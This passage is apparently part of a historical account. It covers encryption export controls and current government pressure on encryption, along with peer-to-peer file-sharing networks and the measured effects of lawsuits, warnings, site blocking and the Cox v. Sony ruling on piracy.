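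Diffie and Landau attribute the change largely to the internet, which created demand for encryption and made information harder to stop at a border. They also point to open-source software, which is written by loose groups of programmers around the world, so no single manufacturer is responsible for it. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheap commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into products they could not then export.

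### Foreign products and use at home

Opponents of export controls counted foreign encryption products to show that the controls were pointless. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association found 143 products from abroad and 133 from the United States. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products' average quality comparable to that of American ones. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in 2016 and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States.

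A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that American software firms were getting encryption from foreign partners, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had benefited. Supply had moved abroad, where the controls could not reach it.

The number of encryption products doesn't show how many people used them, and Diffie and Landau think export controls greatly reduced use, inside the United States as well as abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. People didn't buy word processors or email programs mainly for their security, and security works badly when it is added to a finished product. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but that was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could tell that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore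 sold the weak version to everybody. In 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications. Diffie and Landau judge that the export control policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

The policy's forty-year span makes it look more successful than it was. For about half that time almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption, so there was little to restrain. The serious test began in the 1980s, when companies networked their personal computers, and lasted perhaps fifteen years. Diffie and Landau give other reasons for the slow uptake: encryption was difficult to fit into communication systems, and it cost a lot up front but brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. Both opposed the controls, and harm to Americans at home was a good argument for repeal.

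Their account is still convincing, because Baker describes the same policy from inside the NSA. The agency could tolerate PGP as long as the big firms' products stayed weak. The policy probably delayed mass-market encryption by some years, but how many is guesswork. Countries without controls of their own, such as Denmark, are a poor comparison because people there used American software too.

### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

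Engineers left weak export-grade ciphers in many programs after the rules that had called for them ended. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which exploited the step where a browser and a website agree on a cipher. An attacker on the connection changed the browser's request so that the server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, and vulnerable browsers accepted it. By then an attacker could factor a number of that size, about 155 digits, in hours and then read passwords and other data. Kehl and colleagues cite an estimate that the flaw exposed traffic between Apple or Android devices and hundreds of thousands or millions of websites. In May researchers published a similar attack, Logjam.

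Both attacks worked fifteen years after the government lifted the limit, and Americans were as vulnerable to them as the foreigners it had targeted.

### Pressure on the firms that deploy encryption

In September 2014 Apple and then Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. Most people now got encryption in a product from one of a few companies, as the NSA had feared, and police and intelligence agencies turned to those companies for access to data. End-to-end encryption is the hardest case for the agencies, because only the users' devices have the keys and the company running the service cannot read the content.

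Britain has gone furthest against a single product. Under its Investigatory Powers Act, the government can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple received one aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to customers' iCloud storage on their own devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, and said it still could not offer it there after the government revised the order that autumn. Privacy International notes that the revised order reportedly covered only British users.

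Apple filed a second legal challenge in 2026. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the notice existed, which officials had refused to do for almost two years. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and that a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car and that online data should be no different.

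Because of the notice, British customers have lost a feature that people elsewhere could still turn on in late November. Whether the notice has helped investigators is unknown. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned of an access scheme. Leahy had expected the opposite of Clipper, and neither side has offered figures.

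European Union lawmakers have so far retreated from plans to scan encrypted messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material that would have let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. By mid-2026 the Commission, the member states and the Parliament had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content from the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest of official documents and press reports. A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 allows companies to scan messages voluntarily but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

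The remaining dispute is about unencrypted messages. The Parliament wants to limit scanning to the messages of particular suspects, with prior approval, while many governments want companies to be free to scan everyone's. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), published on the website of a longtime campaigner against the law. On 2 December, six days before the date set for a final agreement, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that important points were still open. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation stays in force until 3 April 2028.

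## File-sharing networks, 1999 to 2005

By the late 1990s people could copy music as easily as software. The MP3 format shrank a song enough to send it over a telephone line, and free programs turned ordinary CDs, which had no copy protection, into MP3 files. Programmers then built a series of networks for exchanging these files, and record companies and film studios sued many of the people who ran them. The networks differed in how much of the system one operator controlled, which determined what a court could shut down.

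### MP3 servers and Napster

The first big collections of songs, around 1998, were on ordinary websites. People found them through a general search engine, and every visitor downloaded from the site's own server, so shutting down that server removed every file on it. Many of these servers belonged to universities, companies or internet providers. Biddle and colleagues recount that copyright owners sent letters demanding removal and occasionally sued, and the sites soon vanished from the mainstream.

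Napster, launched in 1999, was a peer-to-peer network, meaning that its users' computers stored the songs and sent them directly to one another. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit appeals court, describes how it worked. A user installed Napster's free program and put songs in a folder. At each login, the program sent only the names of those files to Napster's servers, which added them to a directory of everything available from users then online. Someone looking for a song typed a title or an artist, and a server returned the matching file names. When the searcher chose one, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that had it, and the two computers connected directly to transfer the song.

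Napster therefore needed very little storage, but its users could not find anything without its directory.

The record companies sued, and Napster relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Sony was not liable for its customers' illegal taping because its video recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. The appeals judges agreed that Napster could not be liable merely for building a system that people could misuse. But Napster also ran the system, and the songs were still available after the record companies' trade body had told it of more than 12,000 infringing files. The judges held that Napster would probably be found liable at trial for contributory infringement, which means knowing of an infringement and materially helping it. They held that it would probably also be found vicariously liable, because it stood to profit from copying that it had the right and ability to stop. They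 treated the directory as "premises" that Napster had to police, much as the owner of a flea market must police stalls selling counterfeits.

The companies then had to list their songs with matching file names, and Napster had to block those files. Users got around the block by changing the spelling of file names. Napster switched off file transfers while it installed a better filter that recognised recordings by their sound. According to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*, the new filter stopped 99.4 percent of the files it should have, letting through 6,000 of every million. In July 2001 Judge Marilyn Patel, who had earlier ruled for Bernstein in the encryption case, ordered Napster to keep transfers off. "The standard is, to get it down to zero," she said. Judge Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, upheld the order for the appeals court and explained that it covered only songs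 the companies had listed.

One order to one company had closed the whole service. The network had already begun to shrink because Napster was blocking more and more songs. The smaller library attracted fewer users, who in turn shared fewer songs.

### Gnutella and Kazaa

Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no directory. Androutsellis-Theotokis and Spinellis explain how it worked in *A Survey of Peer-to-Peer Content Distribution Technologies*. A new user's program needed the address of at least one computer already on the network, which websites such as gnutellahosts.com supplied. To search, the program sent a query to the computers it was connected to. Each checked its own files and passed the query to its other neighbours. A computer with a match sent a reply back along the same path, and the searcher then downloaded the file from it directly.

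Every query had a counter that fell by one at each step, and the computers discarded the query when the counter reached zero. Suppose each computer has four neighbours and the counter starts at seven. The query reaches 4 computers, then 12, then 36, and at most 4,372 in total after seven steps. In a network of a million computers, that is less than half a percent. With a higher starting number, the query would reach more computers but swamp the network with messages.

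Kazaa, which used a system called FastTrack, was a compromise between Napster and Gnutella. Its software chose users' computers with fast connections and spare processing power to act as supernodes. Each supernode indexed the files on the ordinary computers connected to it and passed searches on to other supernodes. If a supernode went offline, its users connected to another. The network's index was therefore split among many users' computers, and the computers holding it changed all the time.

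A court could order a company to stop distributing such a program, but the copies already installed would keep connecting to one another. Gnutella did not even depend on any one company, because its protocol was open and anyone could write a program that used it.

### The Grokster ruling

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs and earned money from advertisements. Grokster's program used FastTrack, and StreamCast's program, Morpheus, used Gnutella. Film studios and record companies sued them, but two lower courts ruled for the software companies. The courts reasoned that, without a central server, the companies did not know of particular infringements while they could still prevent them. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music piracy case in which a court had shielded peer-to-peer companies from liability.

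In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. According to its opinion, published by FindLaw, users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A statistician hired by the studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files on FastTrack were copyrighted, a figure the companies disputed. Justice David Souter set out what lawyers call the inducement rule: anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that follow, even if the device also has lawful uses.

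Souter relied on three kinds of evidence of intent. Both companies had courted Napster's former users, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew with use, most of which was infringing. He added that the income alone would not have proved intent. StreamCast's documents were the most damaging. An executive had written that the company was ready to capture Napster's 32 million users when its free service ended, and the chief technology officer had described getting sued as the best way to get into the news. StreamCast had planned its business on the expectation that it would gain customers from the case against Napster.

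Before Grokster, a company could hope to escape liability by designing a network that it could neither monitor nor control. Afterwards, a company could not defend itself by pointing to its product's lawful uses if there was proof that it meant to encourage infringement. But the Court did not ban the technology or say how much lawful use was enough to protect a product. A company that gave away the same program without encouraging infringement could still rely on the Sony decision.

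The Court has since read the rule narrowly. A jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay $1 billion for continuing to connect subscribers whom copyright owners had repeatedly reported for illegal downloading. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports that the justices threw out the verdict in March 2026. They held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. According to the same report, the decision is likely to make it harder to sue other technology firms, including AI companies, over what their users do.

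### BitTorrent

Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent to solve a different problem, the cost of sending a large file to many people at once. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes how a publisher puts a small file, the "torrent", on an ordinary website. The torrent contains the name and length of the real file, a digital fingerprint of each of its pieces, and the address of a tracker, a server that lists the people who are downloading the file. At least one computer, the seed, must start with a complete copy.

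A downloader's program asks the tracker for a random selection of other computers sharing the file and connects to them. It downloads the file in pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and usually starts with the piece that the fewest of its neighbours have, to keep every piece available. It checks each piece against its fingerprint and then offers it to others. If 1,000 people want a 700-megabyte film, an ordinary server has to send 700 gigabytes. A BitTorrent seed could in principle send a single copy, and the downloaders would supply one another with the rest.

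To make people contribute, Cohen borrowed the tit-for-tat strategy. Each program sends to a fixed number of others at a time, normally four. Every ten seconds it reviews the choice and favours those sending to it fastest. It also sends to one other regardless of speed, picking a new one every thirty seconds, so that newcomers get a start and the program may discover a better partner.

BitTorrent had no search function, so people found torrents on websites, above all Suprnova. These sites and the trackers were central points that a court could close. Pouwelse, Garbacki and colleagues monitored the system from June 2003 to March 2004 for *The BitTorrent P2P File-Sharing System*. When one large tracker failed for 98 hours over Christmas, the number of films available fell from 1,675 to 1,017, which suggests how a closure might affect the system.

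Users accepted this weakness for good reasons. Twenty volunteer moderators checked new files on Suprnova, and they caught the fakes that Pouwelse and colleagues tried to plant there. The researchers concluded that central sites helped keep files genuine but made the system easier to disable. By June 2004 BitTorrent accounted for 53 percent of all peer-to-peer traffic.

### The darknet paper

The best-known analysis of these networks came out in 2002, after Napster's closure and before BitTorrent became popular. Biddle and colleagues, the four Microsoft engineers who described the "break once, break everywhere" weakness of copy protection, used the word "darknet" for all the networks and techniques that people use to share digital content, from swapped disks to Gnutella. They made three assumptions:

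1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

They modeled the users as a graph. Each user is a point, and an arrow runs from one user to another if the second can copy files from the first. The arrows can have labels for speed or delay. In this model a lawsuit removes points or arrows, and what matters is whether files can still get from users who have them to users who want them.

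A network also needs five things to work well, and copyright owners had tried to attack all of them.

| Need | What it does | How copyright owners attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Puts new files into the network | Copy protection |
| Transmission | Carries copies to users | Legal demands to those who ran or hosted the servers |
| Output | Plays or runs the files | A proposed US law to make devices check for hidden marks in films and songs |
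| Search | Lets users find a file | Lawsuits, as against Napster |
| Storage | Keeps copies available over time | Pressure on companies and universities whose machines held large collections |

Biddle and colleagues argued that the law could disable only one of these, a search index open to everybody. The others rely on things people buy for many purposes, such as hard disks, disc burners and internet connections, which were all getting cheaper and better. An open index also exposes the people listed in it, because a record company's lawyer can look up who has a song, like anyone else.

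"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) identified two weaknesses in networks like Gnutella. Most users downloaded files but shared none, which economists call free riding, so a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the content. Uploading used up much of a home user's 56-kilobit modem connection, while one fast line at a university or company could carry about as much as a thousand modems. Sharers were also easy to identify, because other users could see their internet addresses and internet providers could match an address to a customer. Copyright owners could therefore go after the few big sharers instead of every user, which made enforcement much cheaper.

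If lawsuits closed the global networks, the engineers expected sharing to continue among friends, relatives and colleagues. Most people belong to several such groups, so files would pass from one to the next. If everyone belonged to two groups of 30 that overlapped as little as possible, a song shared by one person would reach 58 people in the first round, 1,682 in the second and about 1.4 million in the fourth. If only one recipient in ten passed it on, the fourth round would reach about 1,400. Real groups overlap far more, which slows the spread further. The engineers admitted that these networks would serve users less well than a global one, but they thought that popular titles would still spread easily with the help of a few enthusiasts, and that sharing only among acquaintances would be hard to observe.

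### What followed

The point about identification held up well. Pouwelse and colleagues collected the internet addresses of 90,155 people who downloaded a single computer game. For one *Lord of the Rings* film, nobody finished downloading for the first five days, and the person who released it stayed online throughout, visible to anyone looking for the source. Record companies began suing individual users in 2003.

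Cohen's tit for tat reduced free riding during a download, though *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* showed that a modified program could exploit it. It also gave people no reason to stay after the download finished. Of the 53,883 downloaders of the game whom Pouwelse and colleagues could trace, 17 percent stayed online for more than an hour after finishing, and 3 percent for more than ten hours. As a result, many files became unavailable. Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2010) found in *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* that 38 percent of torrents became unavailable within a month. The files that lasted were the popular ones, about which Biddle and colleagues had been most confident.

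The claim about the search index was only half right. Napster's was shut down, and the sites that listed torrents were the obvious next targets. Zhang, Dhungel and colleagues studied five of the most popular English-language sites in 2008 and 2009 for *Unraveling the BitTorrent Ecosystem*. They found that the sites listed 4.6 million torrents, about 1.2 million of them active, and that the Pirate Bay tracked 90 percent of the active ones. By then, however, many BitTorrent programs could work without a tracker. In one method, users' computers jointly stored the lists of who had which file, each holding a small part. In another, people downloading the same file exchanged addresses directly. The Pirate Bay later shut its tracker down because these methods had replaced it. People still needed a website to find a torrent by name, but a small site was enough, and a new one could copy the listings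 of one that had closed.

The forecast of small linked groups was never properly tested, because the global networks survived. Zhang and colleagues found invitation-only sites alongside the public ones, but unlike circles of friends, these had central operators and user accounts, and typically required a minimum ratio of uploads to downloads. The largest of them ranked among the 300 most visited websites in the world.

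### Secrets that few people hold

The first assumption covers only "widely distributed" items, by which Biddle and colleagues meant those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. Even if only one person in 10,000 is able and willing to extract a copy, a million customers will almost certainly include some. At the same rate, the chance that 50 employees with access to a secret include even one such person is about one in 200. The risk is higher for a valuable secret, because a thief can pick out an insider to bribe or hack, but the owner can also choose, watch and punish 50 people, which nobody can do with a million. The DVD keys fell between the two cases, since few firms held them but every player sold contained one.

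A closed AI model, which customers can use only through its developer's service, is much more like an industrial secret than a song. Millions of people may receive its answers, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so the spread of music files is poor evidence that the weights will leak. If the developer or a thief publishes them, the first assumption holds from then on, and people can share the weights like any other file. They still need a device that can use the file, which is the third need on the engineers' list. Almost any home computer could play an MP3, but the largest models need far more expensive machines.

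## What enforcement against file sharing achieved, 2003 to 2026

Record companies had been suing music fans for almost two years when the Supreme Court ruled on Grokster in 2005. They sued users because closing Napster had sent its users to networks that no court could shut down. Some governments later added warning systems and tougher laws, and courts ordered internet providers to block sites. Economists have measured the effects of many of these steps, usually by comparing countries or people that a step affected strongly with others that it affected less or not at all.

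### Lawsuits against users

On 26 June 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, announced that it would sue people who shared music. Its investigators ran the same file-sharing programs as everyone else, searched for songs that its members owned, and used internet addresses to trace the people offering them. The RIAA sued its first 261 people that September. Five years later it had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the campaign (EFF 2008).

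Most of the people the RIAA sued for file sharing paid between $3,000 and $11,000. Jammie Thomas, the first to go to trial, lost and owed $222,000 for 24 songs until the judge ordered a new trial. The RIAA also sued a Massachusetts grandmother for allegedly using a program that didn't run on her Macintosh, and a West Virginia woman who had died months earlier.

About 35 million Americans were downloading music in the spring of 2003. If the 30,000 cases had been spread among them at random, each person's risk over five years would have been less than one in a thousand, and the expected cost of a $3,000 settlement would have been less than $3 per downloader. The RIAA therefore needed publicity and needed to concentrate on people who offered files to others.

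At first the publicity worked. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reported that the share of American internet users who said in telephone surveys that they downloaded music fell from 29 percent that spring to 14 percent in November and December. Some people may only have become less willing to admit it, but the research firm comScore also recorded big falls in the use of Grokster and Kazaa, according to InternetNews' *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*.

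An earlier fall in file sharing is weaker evidence that enforcement worked. CNN/Money's *Music sharing slows* (2003) credited legal threats for a drop in the number of American households acquiring music files, from 14.5 million in April to 10.4 million in June. The RIAA had sued four students in April for running search engines on campus networks, but it didn't announce its campaign against ordinary users until the last week of June, when nearly all of the drop had already happened.

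Instead of surveying people, Bhattacharjee and three colleagues used software to take regular snapshots of the files that 2,056 Kazaa users offered from March 2003 to March 2004. According to Copyright Evidence's *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)*, an entry in a catalogue of copyright research, they chose these users from the 6,000 most active, with an equal spread of musical genres. They compared behaviour before and after four events: the June announcement, the September lawsuits, a December court ruling that stopped the RIAA from getting names without filing a suit, and a new wave of suits in January.

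Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* quotes the researchers' results. Over the four events, most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90 percent, and most lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third. After the December ruling, the people who had stayed on Kazaa were online more often. The researchers had no comparison group that the threats didn't reach, and people chosen for being unusually active tend to become less active anyway. They also couldn't rule out that some sharers had moved to other networks.

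The network still offered plenty of music, because a downloader needs only one copy of a song. If 1,000 people share a popular song and nine in ten stop, 100 copies remain.

By early 2005 the share of internet users who said they downloaded music was back up to 22 percent. Bachmann (2007), in *Lesson Spurned*, took this as a sign that the deterrent was wearing off. But some of the rise probably came from legal downloads, because the survey question covered music from any source. By then 10 percent of internet users had bought from a service such as iTunes, and 12 percent had used a peer-to-peer network.

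BigChampagne, whose measurements the record companies used, provided firmer evidence that file sharing had recovered. According to EFF, it found that traffic on peer-to-peer networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. In 2008 the RIAA still called the lawsuits a deterrent. In *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation*, Gain (2008) found that each side was sure it was winning.

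### France's warnings

France tried a milder threat with its HADOPI law of 2009, named after the agency that enforced it. The agency sent an email the first time it caught someone sharing files on a peer-to-peer network and a registered letter the second time. After a third offence within a year it could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month. By the end of 2013 the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second ones, and 54 cases had led to legal action.

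Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, asked whether France's graduated response law had raised legal sales. The four biggest record companies gave them weekly iTunes sales figures from July 2008 to May 2011 for France and for Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. They compared the change in France with the change in the other countries, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 125 elsewhere and from 100 to 153 in France. The method attributes only the difference between 125 and 153, a rise of about 22 percent, to the law.

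French sales moved in step with those in the comparison countries until March 2009, when the National Assembly took up the HADOPI bill and Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. After that, French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than the comparison countries' trend implied, or about 90,000 extra songs a week. Rap and hip hop, which French listeners pirated most, gained about 30 percent, rock and pop 17 percent, and classical, folk, jazz and Christian music only 7 percent. Pirates becoming buyers would produce this pattern, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish the differences between genres.

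The study covered only iTunes, when physical formats such as CDs still made up about 80 percent of French music sales. The record companies had an interest in the result, and their international body, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present it. Danaher, Smith and Telang later wrote that they had watched "with concern" how others interpreted their findings.

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) reached a very different conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*. They began with a model of someone who knows that the first warning carries no penalty. Suppose this person values peer-to-peer music at €10 a month more than the alternatives, discounts the future at 1 percent a month, and will quit after one warning. If they expect a 5 percent chance of a warning each month, the total advantage of piracy is 10 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05), or about €167. At a 20 percent chance, it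 is 10 ÷ 0.21, or about €48.

A higher risk of a warning makes piracy less valuable but never worthless. It should therefore make people download less, to delay the warning, but not stop anyone from starting.

To test this, Arnold and colleagues used a survey of 2,000 French internet users from May 2012. Of these, 22 percent used peer-to-peer networks and 30 percent used illegal sources that the agency did not monitor, such as direct download sites. On average, people put the chance of getting caught at 36 percent. Those who thought the risk was high pirated less, but this may be because experienced pirates learn how small the risk is.

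The researchers therefore looked for something that raised perceived risk but had no other link to piracy. They used the mistaken belief, held by 12 percent of people, that the agency also monitored file swapping on discs and memory sticks. With this correction, perceived risk had no statistically significant effect on whether or how often people pirated.

This result does not prove that perceived risk had no effect. Before the correction, a ten-point increase in perceived risk was associated with a one-point lower chance of using peer-to-peer networks. After the correction, the estimate rose to about five points, but it was so imprecise that the true figure could easily have been zero.

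Arnold and colleagues found that unmonitored sources displaced peer-to-peer networks only among people with many pirates in their social circle. In that group, people who used unmonitored sources were less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. Most other people didn't know enough about the law to evade it, and 68 percent of the sample wrongly thought the agency monitored direct downloads.

Both French results can be true. iTunes sales rose 18 months before the agency sent its first warning, so people were reacting to news of the law, and Arnold and colleagues suggest that the publicity taught them about copyright and legal shops. A French survey three years later could compare only people who thought the risk was high with people who thought it was low. If the 2009 debate had led both groups to buy more from iTunes, the comparison would not have shown it.

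The whole rise in sales could have come from 90,000 people each buying one more song a week. If France had ten million peer-to-peer users, that would be less than 1 percent of them, too few for a survey of 2,000 people to detect. The sales and survey figures are therefore compatible.

### Sweden's law of 2009

On 1 April 2009 Sweden brought in a law that made it easier to identify and prosecute file sharers. Peak traffic through the country's internet exchange points that day was about 110 gigabits per second, instead of the usual 160, according to CircleID's *Sweden’s Internet Traffic Drops by a Third*. Traffic had been unusually high in the days before, so some people may have been downloading files before the law took effect.

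*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that Sweden's copyright enforcement law reduced internet traffic by 16 percent and raised music sales by 36 percent in its first six months. Total traffic includes more than file sharing, so file sharing must have fallen by more than 16 percent. If it made up half of all traffic, for instance, it fell by about a third.

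After six months both effects had almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attributed to weak enforcement. The law had made people more afraid of punishment, but few then saw anyone punished. The law's effect was probably already fading in November, when *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* (Beard, 2009) reported that Swedish sales were up 18 percent for the year and named the law as one likely reason.

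Danaher and colleagues could not detect a statistically clear decline in the French gain over two years, though the gap between France and the other countries may have narrowed toward the end. Their study therefore doesn't support the claim in *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) that the gain was equally short-lived.

### Closing and blocking sites

Suing or warning users was expensive and unpopular, so copyright owners put more effort into the sites. By then many people had stopped using peer-to-peer networks for films and got them from cyberlockers, storage services where somebody had uploaded the files. They found the files through linking sites, which listed films but stored none. Authorities can seize a site's servers or order internet providers to block their customers' access to it. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh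 and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of British blocking and offered an explanation for the conflicting results of earlier work.

| Action | Pirated files | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal sales or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload, a cyberlocker, closed in 2012 | Gone with the site | Many links on other sites stopped working | Average rise of less than 10 percent in film revenue |
| kino.to, a German linking site, closed in 2011 | Still online elsewhere | Visits to piracy sites down 4.5 percent | No clear change |
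| The Pirate Bay blocked in Britain, 2012 | Still online | Users moved to other piracy sites and to tools that evade the block | No rise |
| 19 more sites blocked in 2013 and 53 in 2014, in Britain | Still online | Total piracy fell | Legal streaming up 7 to 12 percent among affected users |

Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes, most of it pirated, so after the shutdown anyone wanting to replace it had to find and upload the films again. Within days, some rival cyberlockers stopped letting users download files that other people had uploaded. The gain in sales went to the big films. Smaller releases earned less at the box office, probably because pirates had been recommending them to friends.

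Kino.to was much easier to replace. It had 79 percent of the German market for unlicensed streaming when police closed it in June 2011. Aguiar and colleagues tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain through that year. Former kino.to users cut their visits to piracy sites by only 27 percent. Six months after the closure, the market was split about evenly between an existing rival, a new site called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites, which gave the police many more targets.

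Articles about the closure of kino.to also increased visits to piracy sites by about 35 percent among Germans who read them and had never used kino.to. Most of the increase followed articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk.

In Britain, the court orders bound six internet providers with 98 percent of the market, so the blocks applied to almost everyone and left no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues therefore compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or never. The heavy users changed their habits most in 2013 and 2014, as would be expected if blocking worked.

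Blocking a piracy site leaves its files online. People can use another site, a copy of the blocked one at a new address, or a virtual private network (VPN), a paid service that makes them appear to be in another country. Each of these takes some effort, and piracy sites can be hard to use or carry malicious software.

Someone who regularly uses three sites loses little if a court blocks one. If it blocks all three, they have to find and learn to trust a new one, and may decide to pay for a legal service instead. Many blocks at once may also convince people that the authorities are serious. However, legal streaming was better established by 2013 than in 2012, so the number of sites blocked may not fully explain the difference between the rounds.

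### Cheap legal streaming

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, and it recovered as subscription streaming spread. Most economists who have studied piracy think it reduced sales. A paper published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes this as a general consensus, and *Copyright Professors and Economists* (Hughes and Smith, 2024) counts 35 peer-reviewed studies of the question. But even if piracy reduced sales, enforcement may not have caused the recovery, since a better legal product could also have drawn people away from pirated copies.

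The early legal shops sold songs one at a time, often with copy protection. In 2008 the IFPI estimated that people made 20 illegal downloads for every legal one. With a streaming subscription, an extra song costs the listener nothing, as on a file-sharing network, and the listener doesn't have to search for a good copy or risk a virus. In the 2005 survey that Bachmann used, 15 percent of the people who had given up downloading from networks blamed viruses, pop-up ads and similar trouble, and 13 percent said it was too slow. Only 26 percent mentioned fear of legal trouble. The sample was small, at 142 answers.

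The best evidence on timing comes from Norway. It was a comparison country in the Swedish study because it had no new law in 2009, and its own tougher law took effect only in July 2013. By then, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Collapses As Legal Alternatives Do Their Job*, music piracy had fallen to less than a fifth of its level five years earlier, and film and television piracy had halved. The new law cannot have caused these earlier declines, but without a comparison country it is unclear how much streaming contributed to them.

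Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that streaming on Spotify displaced piracy but also paid downloads, so some of the money it brought in replaced other sales. Aguiar and colleagues suspect that so few kino.to users switched to licensed films partly because good legal services were scarce in 2011.

In the United States, the share of internet users who downloaded music from peer-to-peer services fell from 16 percent at the end of 2007 to 9 percent at the end of 2010, according to figures from the research firm NPD reported by CDRinfo. LimeWire, one of the most popular of these services, shut down in October 2010 after losing in court, but legal music services had also improved over those three years.

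In Arnold and colleagues' model, combining warnings with better legal shops could increase piracy among people who have not yet had a warning. A good legal alternative makes a first warning less harmful to the person who gets it, so that person has less reason to be careful beforehand. The survey data did not allow a test of this, and Norway's experience suggests that any such effect is small compared with the appeal of a good service.

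### Cox v. Sony

Every internet user needs a provider, and there are few providers, so they are the natural place to enforce copyright. British courts ordered them to block sites. American record companies tried to use them against individual customers, by making providers pay for the infringements of people they kept connected.

The music companies' main case was against Cox, an internet provider. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) describes their use of more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm, MarkMonitor. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who didn't pay their bills. An appeals court set aside the jury's $1 billion award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement. If that finding had stood, every provider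 would have had a strong reason to cut off accused customers.

The Supreme Court reversed the finding on 25 March 2026, limiting liability to companies that encourage infringement or tailor a service to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but six joined Clarence Thomas's opinion (Schmitz, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2026). Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, wanted to keep a broader rule under which a company can also be liable for materially contributing to infringement (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

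Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) called the decision a major blow to the industry's strategy and expected it to affect a similar lawsuit. Copyright owners can still sue individual users and operators of piracy sites, but they can no longer count on the threat of damages to make American internet providers police file sharing for them.

### What enforcement bought

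Danaher and colleagues estimated that the French law brought in €13.8 million a year in extra iTunes sales. Apple kept about 30 percent, which left about €9.7 million for artists and labels, while the agency cost about €12 million a year to run. The estimate leaves out films and all other music shops, so the full return may have been higher. It also assumes that the law caused the whole rise in sales. In the United States, a Sony executive called the lawsuits a "money pit", and EFF maintained that none of the money had reached artists.

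Enforcement had the most effect on people who knew the least about file sharing. Among Americans with three years or less of experience online, the proportion downloading music fell from 28 to 13 percent in 2003 and had recovered to only 18 percent by early 2005. Among those with seven years or more, the proportion sharing files of any kind rose from 20 to 27 percent during 2003. In France, the well-connected pirates were the ones who moved to unmonitored sources. In Britain, blocking piracy sites worked once it covered more sites than most people knew about.

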